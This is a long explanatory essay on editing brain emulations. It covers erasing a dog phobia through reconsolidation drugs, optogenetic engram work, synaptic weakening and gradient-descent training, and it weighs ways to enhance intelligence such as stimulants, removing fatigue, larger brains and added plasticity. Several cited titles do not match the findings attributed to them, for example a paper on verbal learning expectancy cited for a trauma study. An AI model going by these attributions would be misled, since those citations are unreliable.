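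A single setting can still have large and sudden effects. Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025), in *Jaxley*, built a small network of detailed model neurons and varied its gain, a number that multiplies the strength of all the connections between them. As they raised the gain, the network went from a stable state to regular firing and then to chaos. Living neurons, however, adjust their own excitability over hours and days, so the update rules in an accurate whole-brain emulation might gradually cancel a change that had worked well on the first day.

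The closest thing to this kind of edit in people is an attempt to weaken fear with propranolol, which blocks some of the receptors for adrenaline and noradrenaline. The idea is that recalling a memory makes it unstable for a few hours, until the brain stores it again, and that a drug could weaken the fear during that time. On the first day, participants learn to fear a stimulus. On the second, researchers remind them of it and give them 40 milligrams of propranolol. On the third, the researchers measure how strongly the participants startle.

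*High Trait Anxiety* pooled six such experiments, with about 100 people who took the drug, and found that their fearful startle had fallen by the third day. Merel Kindt's group in Amsterdam reported several times that the drug reduced fear but left factual memory intact, which is what an editor would want. There is also some evidence from real trauma. *Verbal manipulations of learning expectancy do not enhance reconsolidation* describes a study in which people recalled a traumatic event and then took propranolol or a placebo. A week later, the propranolol group had weaker physical reactions to a description of the event.

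But the results have been hard to repeat. Bos, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation*, tried the method on 44 people and could not reduce their fear. In a 2016 experiment, *Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation*, people who took the drug were less afraid of the stimulus they had recalled than of another one, but comparison with the placebo group showed that this was because fear of the other stimulus had grown. Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues (2019), in *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression*, found an effect that did not last. Two more failures, *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* in 2017 and *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* in 2022, are weaker evidence because the participants hadn't learned the fear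 very well.

The method may depend on conditions that nobody has identified. An emulation would make them easier to look for, since researchers could repeat the reminder many times from the same snapshot. At present, though, a global change of this kind doesn't even reliably have the intended effect.

### Stimulating chosen cells

In the mid-20th century, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield applied small electric currents to patients' brains during epilepsy surgery. When he stimulated parts of the temporal lobe, 8% of the patients vividly recalled events from their lives. Penfield could not choose which memory would come back, because his electrode affected every cell near its tip.

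Mouse experiments have since made the choice possible. In *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014) describe how they tagged the cells involved in one experience. They altered mice so that any active neuron in part of the hippocampus would make a light-sensitive channel, unless the mouse's food contained doxycycline. They took the drug away, gave the mice electric shocks in a box, and put the drug back. The next day they placed the mice in a different, harmless box and shone blue light into their brains through an optical fibre. The mice froze, as frightened mice do. Mice that had never received shocks did not freeze, and neither did mice whose tagged cells belonged to a harmless place.

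The same group then implanted a false fear. They tagged the cells that were active while mice explored one box, A, and later switched those cells on with light while giving the mice shocks in another box, B. When the mice returned to A, they froze, although they had never been shocked there. They did not freeze in a third box, so they had not simply become more fearful everywhere. However, they were less afraid of B than mice that had received the same shocks without the light, so the edit had damaged the true memory they were forming at the time.

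The implanted fear was also much simpler than a false memory of an event. It joined an existing memory of a place to a real shock, and nobody has yet written a whole new episode into a brain. The method failed in CA1, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus, where a single place activates 40% to 70% of the cells, compared with 2% to 6% in the region where it worked. Ramirez and his colleagues suspected that activating so many cells at once, in a region that relies on precise timing, doesn't bring back the memory of any particular place. Later work found that CA1 cells can trigger recall if the light flashes four times a second instead of twenty. Editors of an emulation could avoid this problem by replaying a natural pattern of spikes exactly.

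The timing of the tagging also matters. *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning* (2026) reported that cells tagged during the shock or while the mice were freezing could bring the fear back, but cells tagged before the shock or while the mice were moving about could not.

Some evidence suggests that reactivating cells can affect behaviour flexibly. In *Hippocampal engrams configure prefrontal context representations to guide flexible decisions*, Julian, Kaminsky and colleagues (2026) trained mice to use different rules in different settings. Reactivating the cells for one setting made the mice apply its rule, whichever movement the rule called for. An edit that acts through such a rule is more likely to work in new situations than one that triggers a fixed response.

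### Changing the synapses that hold a memory

The effect of light stimulation usually ends when the light goes off, so a lasting edit has to change what the brain has stored. *Kinase and Phosphatase Engagement Is Dissociated Between Memory Formation and Extinction* describes an experiment in which Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues gave animals shocks while using light, instead of a tone, to stimulate the fibres that carry sound to the amygdala. The animals learned to fear the stimulation. Low-rate light pulses then weakened the synapses and switched the fear off, and high-rate pulses strengthened them and switched the fear back on.

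Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2021), in *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation*, edited mice's fear of a real tone. They made fewer than 15% of the neurons in two hearing areas sensitive to light. The synapses from these neurons to the amygdala do not normally strengthen during a single pairing of tone and shock, so the researchers primed them with 30 seconds of flashing light just before training. The fear of the tone then came to depend on these synapses. A day later, the researchers used light to weaken them, and the mice froze much less at the tone for up to 14 days. Another group of mice given the same treatment stayed just as afraid of the box where they had been shocked. Strengthening the synapses again brought back the fear of the tone. In mice without the priming, weakening the same synapses had no effect.

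This is the best evidence so far that an edit can be both effective and specific, but it comes from groups of six to eight mice. The researchers had arranged beforehand for the memory to form in synapses they could control, and they tested only a few other behaviours. *Memory Synapses Are Defined by Distinct Molecular Complexes* notes about similar experiments that nobody has shown that the light weakens only the synapses that store the memory. It may also weaken many others that carry the light-sensitive channel.

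An emulation would allow a much more exact version. If the woman's fear began after her brain became software, researchers might have snapshots from before and after the attack. They could then reverse the change in chosen synapses only:

w_new = w_now − m · (w_after − w_before)

Here w is the strength of a synapse, and m is 1 for the synapses the editors choose and 0 for the rest. Choosing m is the hard part, because she learned other things in the same few hours and some of them probably changed the same synapses. If the attack happened before her brain was scanned, the editors would have no earlier snapshot to compare and would have to work out which synapses matter by watching her recall the attack.

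Adding a memory would be harder than removing one. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* lists four kinds of evidence that would show that synapses store memories. One is that making the right synaptic changes in an animal gives it the memory of an experience it never had. There is very little evidence that anyone can do this.

### Training the model by gradient descent

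Editors may not know which synapses to change but may still be able to describe the behaviour they want. They could then use gradient descent, the method that trains most artificial neural networks. They write a loss, which is a number that measures how far the emulation is from the desired behaviour. Software calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the loss, and then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. In the version that Deistler and colleagues used for many of their models, the update is

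θ ← θ − γ · ∇L / ‖∇L‖^β

where θ is the list of parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and γ sets the size of the step. They chose β between 0.8 and 0.99, which keeps a very steep gradient from causing a huge jump. When β is 0.9, a gradient 1,000 times larger makes the step only about twice as long.

For the woman with the fear of dogs, the loss might be

L(θ) = F(θ) + λ · Σₖ Dₖ(θ)

F measures how strongly she reacts to dogs, and each Dₖ measures how much her behaviour on some unrelated task k differs from that of an unedited copy. The number λ sets how much weight the editors give to leaving her otherwise unchanged. This builds the first two tests of an edit into the training, but the training protects only the abilities that the chosen tasks test. If nobody included a task about recognising animals, the training might remove her fear by making her unable to recognise a dog, or it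 might alter what she cares about.

Gradient descent also needs a model in which small changes to the parameters have small, measurable effects. The simplest neuron models suit it poorly because their cells either fire or don't. More detailed models follow the voltage as it rises and falls steeply but smoothly during a spike. Until recently, software for simulating such neurons couldn't calculate gradients efficiently, but Jaxley can.

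Jaxley is much faster than the older method, which changes one parameter at a time and reruns the simulation. For a network of 2,000 detailed neurons and a million synapses, Jaxley took 21 seconds to simulate a fifth of a second of activity, and 144 seconds to calculate the gradient for all 3.2 million parameters. The older method would have taken over two years to calculate the same gradient. Deistler and colleagues also trained a network of 20 neurons to judge whether the average of a noisy signal was positive or negative, with 99.9% accuracy. A larger network with about 106,000 parameters learned to recognise handwritten digits with 94.2% accuracy.

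Fitting models to living cells was harder. After training on 15,000 pairs of images and recordings, a model of a mouse retinal cell had an average correlation of only 0.25 with new recordings. For four cortical neurons, a thousand parallel runs of gradient descent closely matched the measured voltages, but an older method that breeds and selects random variants did about as well on the same kind of hardware. Gradient descent did better on a single-neuron model with 1,390 parameters, where the older method's error was still about a hundred times higher after five times as many rounds.

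Training the digit network barely changed the overall range of its parameter values, but resetting some groups of parameters to their values before training sometimes cut its accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing. An edit to an emulation could therefore destroy a skill even if the emulation's statistics still looked normal.

Calculating a gradient with Jaxley takes 3 to 20 times as much computation as running the simulation. If the same ratio held for a human emulation that cost $8,000 to $40,000 an hour to run, calculating gradients would cost roughly $7 to $220 per second of experience. A thousand training steps, each based on a hundred one-second examples, would cost between $700,000 and $22 million. That might be affordable for an edit that thousands of copies could share. The bigger obstacle is the length of the simulations. The Jaxley paper reports fitting recordings of up to one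 second and describes longer simulations as difficult. Panicking at a dog takes several seconds, and an edit to the update rules might need training over simulated days.

### Adding new structure

Editors could also add neurons or connections that the original brain never had. Surgeons adding tissue to a living brain would have to prevent rejection, supply the tissue with blood, and thread new fibres through the old ones. The forum participant notes that none of this would be a problem in an emulation. The new parts would still have to work with the old ones, though, and there is no precedent for adding a section to an adult brain.

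The nearest natural case is the hippocampus, which keeps producing new neurons in adult mice. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, describes evidence that these neurons gradually blur older memories, so a mouse that learned to fear one place begins to fear similar places too. Blocking the new neurons kept the memories precise, and adding more sped up the blurring. Another mouse study, *Hippocampal neurogenesis enhancers promote forgetting of remote fear memory after hippocampal reactivation*, found that boosting new neurons helped mice forget an old fear after they had recalled it. Editors could reduce the risk by starting new connections at zero strength, so they changed nothing at first, but the connections might disturb what was already there as learning strengthened them.

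### Removing a fear but keeping the memory

The woman who fears dogs wants to stop panicking, but she also wants to remember the attack and to know that strange dogs sometimes bite. Weakening synapses seems the most promising method. The editors could show copies of her dogs and other animals, record which neurons fire, and trace the connections from the neurons that respond to dogs to the parts of the amygdala that drive her panic. They would weaken those connections in one copy and compare it with an unedited copy.

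There is good reason to think they could reduce the panic and spare her knowledge. The mice in the tone experiment lost one fear without losing another, and the successful propranolol studies reduced people's fear without affecting what they knew. But a memory is rarely stored in one place. Roy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, examined 247 regions of the mouse brain after the animals had learned to fear a box. In 117 regions, significantly more cells were active than in untrained mice, both when the mice learned the fear and when they recalled it. This is only indirect evidence that all 117 store part of the memory. The researchers then used light to reactivate the tagged cells in several of these regions, and found seven, not previously known to hold this kind of memory, where this made mice freeze. Reactivating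 several regions together produced stronger recall than reactivating one. If the woman's fear is spread out in the same way, weakening one pathway might only make the panic milder.

The places important to a memory can also change with time. In a mouse study described in *Integrating Spatial Working Memory and Remote Memory*, researchers numbed part of the frontal cortex at different times after the animals learned a fear. This had little effect after one or three days but greatly reduced the fear after 18 or 36 days. A map that editors made soon after the attack might be wrong a month later.

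Other circuits may take over from the ones that the editors weaken. When Jeong and colleagues weakened the synapses five minutes after training instead of a day later, the mice still formed a normal fear memory, apparently using different cells. The weakening did work when they waited 30 minutes. *Developing of Focal Ischemia in the Hippocampus or the Amygdala* found that rats could still learn a fear soon after losing blood flow to either the hippocampus or the amygdala, as long as the other still worked. *A hippocampal circuit linking dorsal CA2 to ventral CA1* mentions that suddenly switching off the hippocampus impairs old memories, while animals that lost it long ago can often recall them, perhaps because other regions have adapted. An edit could therefore appear more effective in a test right afterwards than in one a few months later.

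A mouse that shows no fear may still have the memory. *The first two decades of CREB-memory research* describes two experiments on amygdala neurons that held a fear memory. Mice showed less fear while researchers silenced the neurons, but the fear returned afterwards. When another team killed the neurons, the mice no longer showed the fear. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* describes a third experiment, in which researchers gave mice a drug that stopped their synapses from strengthening after training. The mice seemed to have forgotten the shock, but they froze when the researchers used light to reactivate the cells tagged during training.

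Exposure therapy has the same weakness. It teaches people that the thing they fear is safe, but the old memory survives, and *Ensemble coding of context-dependent fear memory in the amygdala* notes that the fear can return in a different place. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Extinction-restraint intervention eradicates fear memory encoded in BLA engram cells*, taught mice to fear a tone and then played it without shocks over three days until they calmed down. A few shocks without the tone brought the fear back, as did using light to reactivate the amygdala cells that encoded the original memory. Confining mice in a narrow tube for six hours after each day's session protected them from relapse, apparently because it released dopamine into the amygdala, an effect that an editor could imitate in an emulation without the confinement.

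Activating a pleasant memory might also help. In *Reactivating hippocampal-mediated memories during reconsolidation to disrupt fear*, Grella, Fortin and colleagues (2022) switched on the cells linked to a positive experience while mice were recalling a fear, and the fear stayed weaker afterwards. Editors of an emulation could combine this with weakening synapses in several regions. They could then try to trigger a relapse by showing the woman new dogs in new places, frightening her again, and reactivating the cells from the attack.

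Even if she passed all of that, she would keep learning, and the fear could return. *Memory Trace for Fear Extinction* reports that in mice, some synapses grow when the animal learns a fear, shrink when it unlearns the fear, and recover when it learns the fear again. The woman might become frightened again after a single growl. She could also talk herself back into the fear, because she would still remember being attacked and could conclude that dogs are dangerous. Deleting that knowledge would make the edit more durable, but it would defeat the purpose. To check for a slow relapse, the editors would have to run her for months. Running a single early emulation for three months, or 2,160 hours including sleep, would cost $17 million to $86 million, and running an unedited copy for comparison would double that.

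### Small tweaks or a thorough clear-out

Smigrodzki expected editing to go much further than removing one fear. He thought an emulation would be able to keep its most important memories and attitudes as "protected content" and erase the rest. This would matter to an old emulation, because Hanson expects minds to grow inflexible with experience, as software does, until they have to retire after a few centuries of subjective life. Hanson called Smigrodzki's hope wishful thinking. He answered that programmers already try to make old software flexible again by reorganising its code, and that this is very hard and has only limited success. He forecasts only "a limited set of tweaks", meaning small useful changes that don't require understanding how the whole brain is organised, though he imagines a time when 1,000 of them are available.

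The mouse experiments partly support Smigrodzki. Researchers weakened one fear, spared another, and then reversed the change, even though they were far from understanding a mouse's brain. With an emulation, they could choose their targets much more precisely.

But clearing out a mind is a far larger task than removing one thing from it, because the editors would have to identify everything worth keeping. In the part of the hippocampus that Ramirez and colleagues studied, each place activated up to about 6% of the cells, and two different places activated independent sets. Suppose the woman chose just 50 memories to protect, and each used a random 6% of such cells. The share of cells that belonged to none of the 50 would be

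0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

The editors could safely clear only about 5% of the cells. Editing synapses instead would let them remove more, but they would need to know what each synapse contributed to every protected memory, and nobody has come close to knowing that even in a mouse. The evidence therefore favours Hanson's limited set of tweaks over a thorough clear-out, though those tweaks could well include removing or weakening a particular memory.

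## Raising an emulated mind's intelligence by design

Making the emulated woman more intelligent than she was before her scan is harder than weakening a phobia of dogs. Most people aren't terrified of dogs, so editors repairing the phobia know roughly what a good result would look like. To raise her intelligence, they would have to improve a brain that isn't broken, and nobody has a design for a better one.

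### Faster, more numerous or better

*Superintelligence 5*, notes from a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares the book's three kinds of superhuman mind to a baker who improves by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and can be improved by adding more of them or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

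An emulation's owners could buy faster chips to speed her up, or start more copies, without knowing how the woman thinks. Direct enhancement means improving the mind itself. To test for it, researchers could give an edited and an unedited copy of her the same new problems, running each copy alone, at the same speed and for the same amount of subjective time. If the edited copy does better across many kinds of problem, the edit has made her more intelligent.

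Running many fast copies of an emulated mind could indirectly lead to greater intelligence, but only if the copies discovered how to improve the mind they share. A thousand fast copies of a good neuroscientist might do so.

### Why copying a brain doesn't show how to improve one

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) asks whether human-level AI, in which he includes brain emulations, would soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human. He thinks it would if people created the human-level AI by an "extendible method", one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Ordinary human reproduction is not obviously extendible, because, as Chalmers notes, getting better at sex does not produce more intelligent children.

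Brain emulation, like reproduction, does not yield ever greater intelligence as the method improves. Better scans and unit models make a copy more faithful, but once the copy behaves just like the person scanned, further accuracy does not make it more intelligent. Chalmers concludes that emulation alone will not produce superhuman intelligence and that some other method must supplement it.

Chalmers still expects such a method to follow. Emulations on fast hardware or in large groups could speed up research, experiments on them could teach people how thinking works, and people might also modify the emulations directly. These are sensible reasons to expect smarter machines of some kind, but the first two could just as easily lead to AI that isn't based on the woman's brain. Only direct modification would make her emulation more intelligent, and Chalmers doesn't say what the modification would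 be.

He also considers the possibility that human brains are at a local maximum, which means that no easy path leads from minds like ours to better ones. He finds this unlikely but does not rule it out. An average brain is not at a maximum, since other brains of the same general design do much better. But the makers of an emulation would probably scan somebody very able, and would then have to improve on one of the best brains that the design has produced.

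### The evolutionary objection

If a small change to the brain greatly raised intelligence with no drawbacks, some of our ancestors would probably have had it by chance and left more descendants, and by now everyone would have it. Writers sometimes call this the Algernon argument, after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. Surgery raises the mouse's intelligence, but the gain soon fades.

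In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turn the objection into a question about each proposed change: if it would be an improvement, why haven't people already evolved that way? They compare evolution to a great engineer and look for cases in which a much worse engineer could still improve on its work. They find three kinds of good answer to the question. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) updates them.

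One answer is that the tradeoffs have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and in newborns the share is about 60%. Food was scarce for most of human history, so a brain that used more energy could have been fatal. The birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head, and a longer childhood would have left more time to die before having children. None of these limits applies to an emulation, though it still needs energy. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them could use about 14 megawatts, roughly 700,000 times as much as a living brain, but the owners could buy more electricity.

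The demands on brains have changed too. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that watching for predators and enemies was once useful, while office work rewards hours of attention to a page. They would consider giving up some ability to smell, navigate or detect motion for a better grasp of abstract symbols. An emulation that works at a virtual desk could do without even more of these abilities. However, no one knows how to make an adult's smell circuits do mathematics instead.

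Another answer is that natural selection favoured whatever left the most surviving offspring, while an emulation's owners may want something else, such as proofs or software. They might therefore gain from reducing her interest in food, sex or status, although this would redirect her abilities more than increase them and would change what she cares about.

The remaining answer is that evolution could not make the change, or has not had time. Evolution can't build silicon chips, and it can't pass through a bad intermediate stage to reach a better design. For example, people might be better off without an appendix, but Bostrom and colleagues suggest that evolution may be unable to shrink it away because a smaller appendix becomes inflamed more often. An engineer who understood the whole system could make all the necessary changes at once. Bostrom and colleagues also calculate that a recessive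 mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years, or most of the history of our species.

Bostrom and colleagues warn that even where evolution lacked the engineer's particular tool, it may have had another way to get the same effect. For example, an editor could double the strength of a receptor throughout the emulated brain by changing one number. Evolution had no such number to change, but mutations can easily produce more of a receptor, so the objection still applies. It is strongest against simple changes to brain chemistry, weaker against a larger brain, and weakest against attached software, where it has almost no force.

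### Imitated drugs

Stimulants are the obvious drugs to imitate, because healthy people already take them to work better. They mostly increase the action of dopamine and noradrenaline. An emulation's editors could do the same by adjusting its receptors or the rate at which its cells reabsorb the two chemicals.

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies of single doses in people who were not short of sleep. They measured each effect as

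d = (average score on the drug − average score on placebo) / standard deviation

Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, had an overall effect of 0.21, on a scale where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. Its largest effects were on recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). Modafinil, which doctors prescribe for narcolepsy, had an effect of 0.12, and the analysis detected no effect from dextroamphetamine. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so effects of the same size on IQ would be about three points for methylphenidate and two for modafinil. That comparison is generous, because the studies used narrow laboratory tasks, and Roberts and colleagues used the highest dose wherever a study tested several. They also could not get the data they requested from 23 studies.

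Results are worse on harder tasks. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 people methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, each at least a week apart. Participants had to choose which items to pack into a knapsack with a weight limit so that the contents were worth as much as possible. This is hard because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of items, and trying items at random works badly. On methylphenidate, people spent 29 seconds longer on each attempt than on placebo. They also moved more items in and out, but gained less from each move. The drugs had no significant effect on how often participants found the best solution, and slightly lowered the average value of what they packed.

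The people who had made the most productive moves on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while the least productive tended to rise above it. Bowman and colleagues attribute this to less systematic choices, starting with the first full knapsack each person tried. If the finding holds generally, adding a stimulant to an emulation of an exceptionally able person could make it perform worse.

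Methylphenidate did not clearly help students in an exam either. Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, had 75 students study four short texts and take an exam the next day. Students averaged 6.4 out of 10 if they took only placebos, 6.6 if they took the drug before studying, and 7.0 if they took it before the exam. The differences were not statistically significant, but the groups were small. The gap between 6.4 and 7.0 has a standard error of about 0.4, so a benefit of a whole grade point remains possible. *Enhancement stimulants* describes a double-blind test of mixed amphetamine salts (Adderall) that found no effect on many measures of memory, creativity and self-control, but the study was large enough to detect only medium-sized or larger effects.

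Brain scans suggest why the gains are small. Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025) found that stimulants changed connections involved in arousal and reward but not the brain's standard attention networks. The drugs seem to make people more alert and make tasks feel more worthwhile, without increasing their capacity for attention.

Limiting the change to one region of the emulated brain might help, but even a local change can impair other abilities. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment by Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh, who passed weak currents through people's scalps while they learned new number symbols. Stimulating one area helped people learn the symbols but made them use what they had learned less automatically, and stimulating another area did the reverse. An emulation's owners might accept such a trade-off if they wanted her for a single job, but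 the change would not make her more intelligent in general.

### Removing fatigue

An emulation doesn't need to stay tired. Its owners could save a snapshot when it was well rested and start each task from there, but it would then forget everything it had done since the snapshot. To keep its memories, they would have to reset only the parts of its brain that produce tiredness. They could also hold its simulated blood sugar steady. Hard thinking lowers people's blood sugar by about 5% even over short periods, and raising it has improved their performance on demanding tasks.

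Studies of sleep loss show roughly how much preventing fatigue could help. In 2010 Julian Lim and David Dinges pooled 70 studies of people who had gone without sleep for up to two days. Lapses of attention became much more common, with an effect size of nearly 0.8. Accuracy on reasoning problems fell only slightly, with an effect size of about 0.13, and that drop could have been due to chance. Preventing fatigue would therefore help most with long, monotonous work. It would bring the woman's average performance closer to her best without improving her best.

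Stimulants already do some of this. Kay and colleagues found that stimulants reversed the effects of sleeping less on behaviour and brain connections. An earlier meta-analysis found that modafinil helped sleep-deprived people more than rested people.

Bostrom and Sandberg are cautious about abolishing sleep. An emulation could safely stop sleeping if sleep only saved energy, but sleep also appears to help the brain store memories and regulate the strength of its synapses, and it has functions that researchers don't fully understand. An emulation accurate enough to learn as a person does would probably need sleep for the same reasons. Until somebody knows what sleep does to each synapse, an emulation's owners would do better to speed up its sleep than to remove it.

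### A bigger brain

People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. Bostrom and Sandberg gave the correlation as 0.33 in 2008, and the 2021 update gives 0.4. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled 88 studies and found a lower correlation, 0.24, after including many unpublished results.

Brain volume varies between adults of the same sex with a standard deviation of about 10%. If r is the correlation and p is the percentage by which one brain exceeds another, the difference in IQ that a straight line predicts is

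ΔIQ = r × 15 × (p / 10)

Given a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, a brain 10% larger than average predicts an IQ 3.6 points higher. Brain volume accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores (0.24 squared).

Enlarging someone's brain might not make them more intelligent, even if people with larger brains tend to score higher on tests. Good nutrition in childhood, for example, could raise both brain size and test scores even if size itself had no effect. Comparing siblings removes much of this problem, because they grow up in the same home. A study of 36 pairs of sisters in 2000 found no tendency for the one with the larger brain to score higher, but it was too small to be conclusive. In 2019 James Lee and colleagues studied about 1,000 people, many of them siblings, and found a correlation of 0.18 between brain size and intelligence within families, after correcting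 for measurement error. This makes a small causal effect of brain size more likely but doesn't prove it, because siblings still differ in their genes and in their health before and after birth, and some genes may affect size and intelligence separately.

Sex differences are another reason for caution. Men's brains are about 10% larger than women's on average, but their average IQ scores are nearly the same. Other differences in how a brain develops can cancel out any effect of extra volume.

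An emulation has no skull, so its owners might want to double its brain volume. The formula predicts that this would add 36 IQ points, but a doubled brain is ten standard deviations above the average size, and the studies include nobody close to that. The data also can't show whether IQ rises by the same amount for each extra cubic centimetre or for each extra 10%. The two assumptions give similar predictions within the normal range but very different ones for a doubled brain. The last column below compounds the 10% increases, and it takes about 7.3 of them to double the volume.

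| Correlation | 10% larger | Doubled, same gain per cubic centimetre | Doubled, same gain per 10% step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (within families) | 2.7 points | 27 points | 20 points |
| 0.24 (2015 meta-analysis) | 3.6 points | 36 points | 26 points |
| 0.40 (Bostrom and colleagues) | 6.0 points | 60 points | 44 points |

These figures for a doubled brain are not forecasts. The gain could level off after 20%, or a doubled brain could fail to work. People with naturally large brains also grew them over many years, with all the parts developing together, which is very different from adding 86 billion neurons to an adult brain.

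The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram is more hopeful in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*. He observes that artificial neural networks have gained new abilities as they have grown, and speculates about whether a brain far larger than ours could use millions of concepts, compared with the roughly 30,000 common words in human languages. The comparison also depends on training, because engineers train a large network at full size from the start and usually give it more data than a small one.

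### Wiring and training new neurons

Suppose the editors add 10% more neurons, or 8.6 billion, and must decide what to connect them to. If each new neuron gets the usual 2,000 or so outgoing synapses, the brain needs 10% more synapses, but any two neurons are less likely to be connected than before. Keeping that likelihood the same would take 21% more synapses, because the number of neurons and the number of synapses per neuron would both rise by 10%. Doubling the neurons at the same likelihood of connection would quadruple the synapses, and the memory needed to store them would grow from 3–5 petabytes to 12–20. Most connections in the cortex are local, so the number of synapses needed would probably grow faster than the number of neurons but slower than its square.

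Random connections would add noise. A safer way to begin is to duplicate neurons that already do something useful. Suppose a neuron sends signals of strength w to another cell. The editors replace it with two copies that receive the same inputs, and give each copy's outgoing synapse a strength of w/2. As long as the copies fire together, the other cell receives

w/2 + w/2 = w

and nothing in the woman's behaviour changes. In 2015 Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens used this method to widen artificial networks without losing what they had already learned.

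Two neurons that always fire together are no more useful than one, so the editors would have to make them slightly different and let learning increase the difference. Chen and his colleagues were able to do this by training the wider network with gradient descent, but an emulation would normally learn by its own update rules. Those rules might treat two weak synapses differently from one strong synapse. They might also restore each weakened synapse to its old strength, which would double the signal.

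The woman would then need experience to train the new neurons. A year of experience would cost $70 million to $350 million at the early prices of $8,000 to $40,000 an hour, and take 73 days at five times human speed. Nobody knows whether a year would be enough. Children take about two decades to train a brain of ordinary size, and they start with circuits that change much more easily than an adult's. The new neurons might also damage her old skills, since new neurons in an adult mouse's hippocampus seem to degrade its older memories.

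Evolution enlarged the cortex differently, by changing how it grows. The gene ARHGAP11B exists only in humans and their extinct relatives, and makes the cells that produce cortical neurons divide more often. Wieland Huttner's group in Dresden and its collaborators put the gene into marmoset fetuses, whose cortex grew larger and began to fold. They did not let the fetuses develop to birth, so the experiment could not show whether the animals would have been more intelligent. In a later study, adult mice with the gene had a larger cortex and did better on some tests of flexible memory.

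Genes like this would do little to improve an adult emulation, because they alter growth that finished before birth. The editors could try to emulate a fetus with altered genes and let its brain grow in software. That would require accurate rules for how a brain develops, which nobody has, and it would produce a new person instead of a cleverer version of the woman.

### Better memory and youthful learning

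Changing how synapses learn would not require adding neurons. The most famous attempt involved the NMDA receptor, which opens only if the signalling chemical glutamate arrives while the receiving cell is already active. This helps the synapse detect when two neurons are active together. When the receptor opens, calcium enters the cell and can strengthen the synapse. Young animals have more of a version of the receptor containing a part called NR2B, which stays open longer and so links events further apart in time.

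In 1999 Joe Tsien's group at Princeton bred mice that kept making extra NR2B in the forebrain as adults. Their synapses strengthened more readily. The mice could still recognise a familiar object after three days, when ordinary mice had forgotten it, but after a week they remembered it no better than ordinary mice. They also did better in a water maze and in fear learning. Someone editing an emulation could imitate the change by lengthening one time constant in its synapse model.

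This looks like the kind of simple improvement that should not exist according to the evolutionary objection. Either it has a hidden drawback, or better memory of this kind gave wild mice little advantage. In 2001 another laboratory found some evidence of a drawback, reporting that the same mice reacted more strongly to lasting pain, apparently because the extra NR2B affected regions that process it. An emulation's editors could leave those regions unchanged, but only if they knew about the problem.

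Cells other than neurons can also improve learning. In 2013 Maiken Nedergaard, Steven Goldman and colleagues transplanted human precursors of glia, the brain's supporting cells, into newborn mice. Many grew into astrocytes, which are much larger and more complex in people than in mice. The mice's synapses strengthened more easily, and the animals learned faster in maze and fear tests than mice given mouse cells. This is good evidence that an emulation may need accurate models of glia. It is much weaker evidence about how to improve on a human brain because, like the experiment with the cortex-enlarging gene, it gave animals something that people already have.

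Keeping an adult brain as changeable as a child's would go further. As the brain matures, nets of protein and sugar form around some neurons and help hold their connections in place. In 2002, researchers dissolved these nets in the visual cortex of adult rats and restored a form of plasticity that the animals normally lose when young. In a 2013 trial, adult men took valproate, an epilepsy drug that may have a similar effect, while learning to name musical notes by ear. The men on valproate did somewhat better than those on placebo, but the trial had only 24 participants and tested a skill quite separate from intelligence.

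Perineuronal nets probably protect some memories from erasure. In a 2009 experiment, Nadine Gogolla and colleagues dissolved the nets in the amygdala of adult mice, then taught the animals a fear. Ordinary retraining could then erase the fear, which survives such retraining in normal adults. Being able to erase a fear might help someone with a phobia, but a brain that is easier to teach may also lose other memories more easily. For an emulation, the main benefit of keeping its plasticity might be a longer career, since it could go on learning new trades after an ordinary mind had grown inflexible, though it would not necessarily reason any better in its first year.

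A larger working memory would help more directly with reasoning by letting the woman keep more steps of an argument in mind. Wolfram puts the adult limit at about five to seven chunks of information and notes that larger and more developed brains can usually hold more. The brain seems to hold these chunks partly through activity that continues after the original signal has gone. Editors might strengthen the connections that sustain this activity, but connections that are too strong could leave her stuck on one thought or make the activity spread. Editors could instead duplicate the working memory circuits, if they could find them and train the rest of the brain to use the copies.

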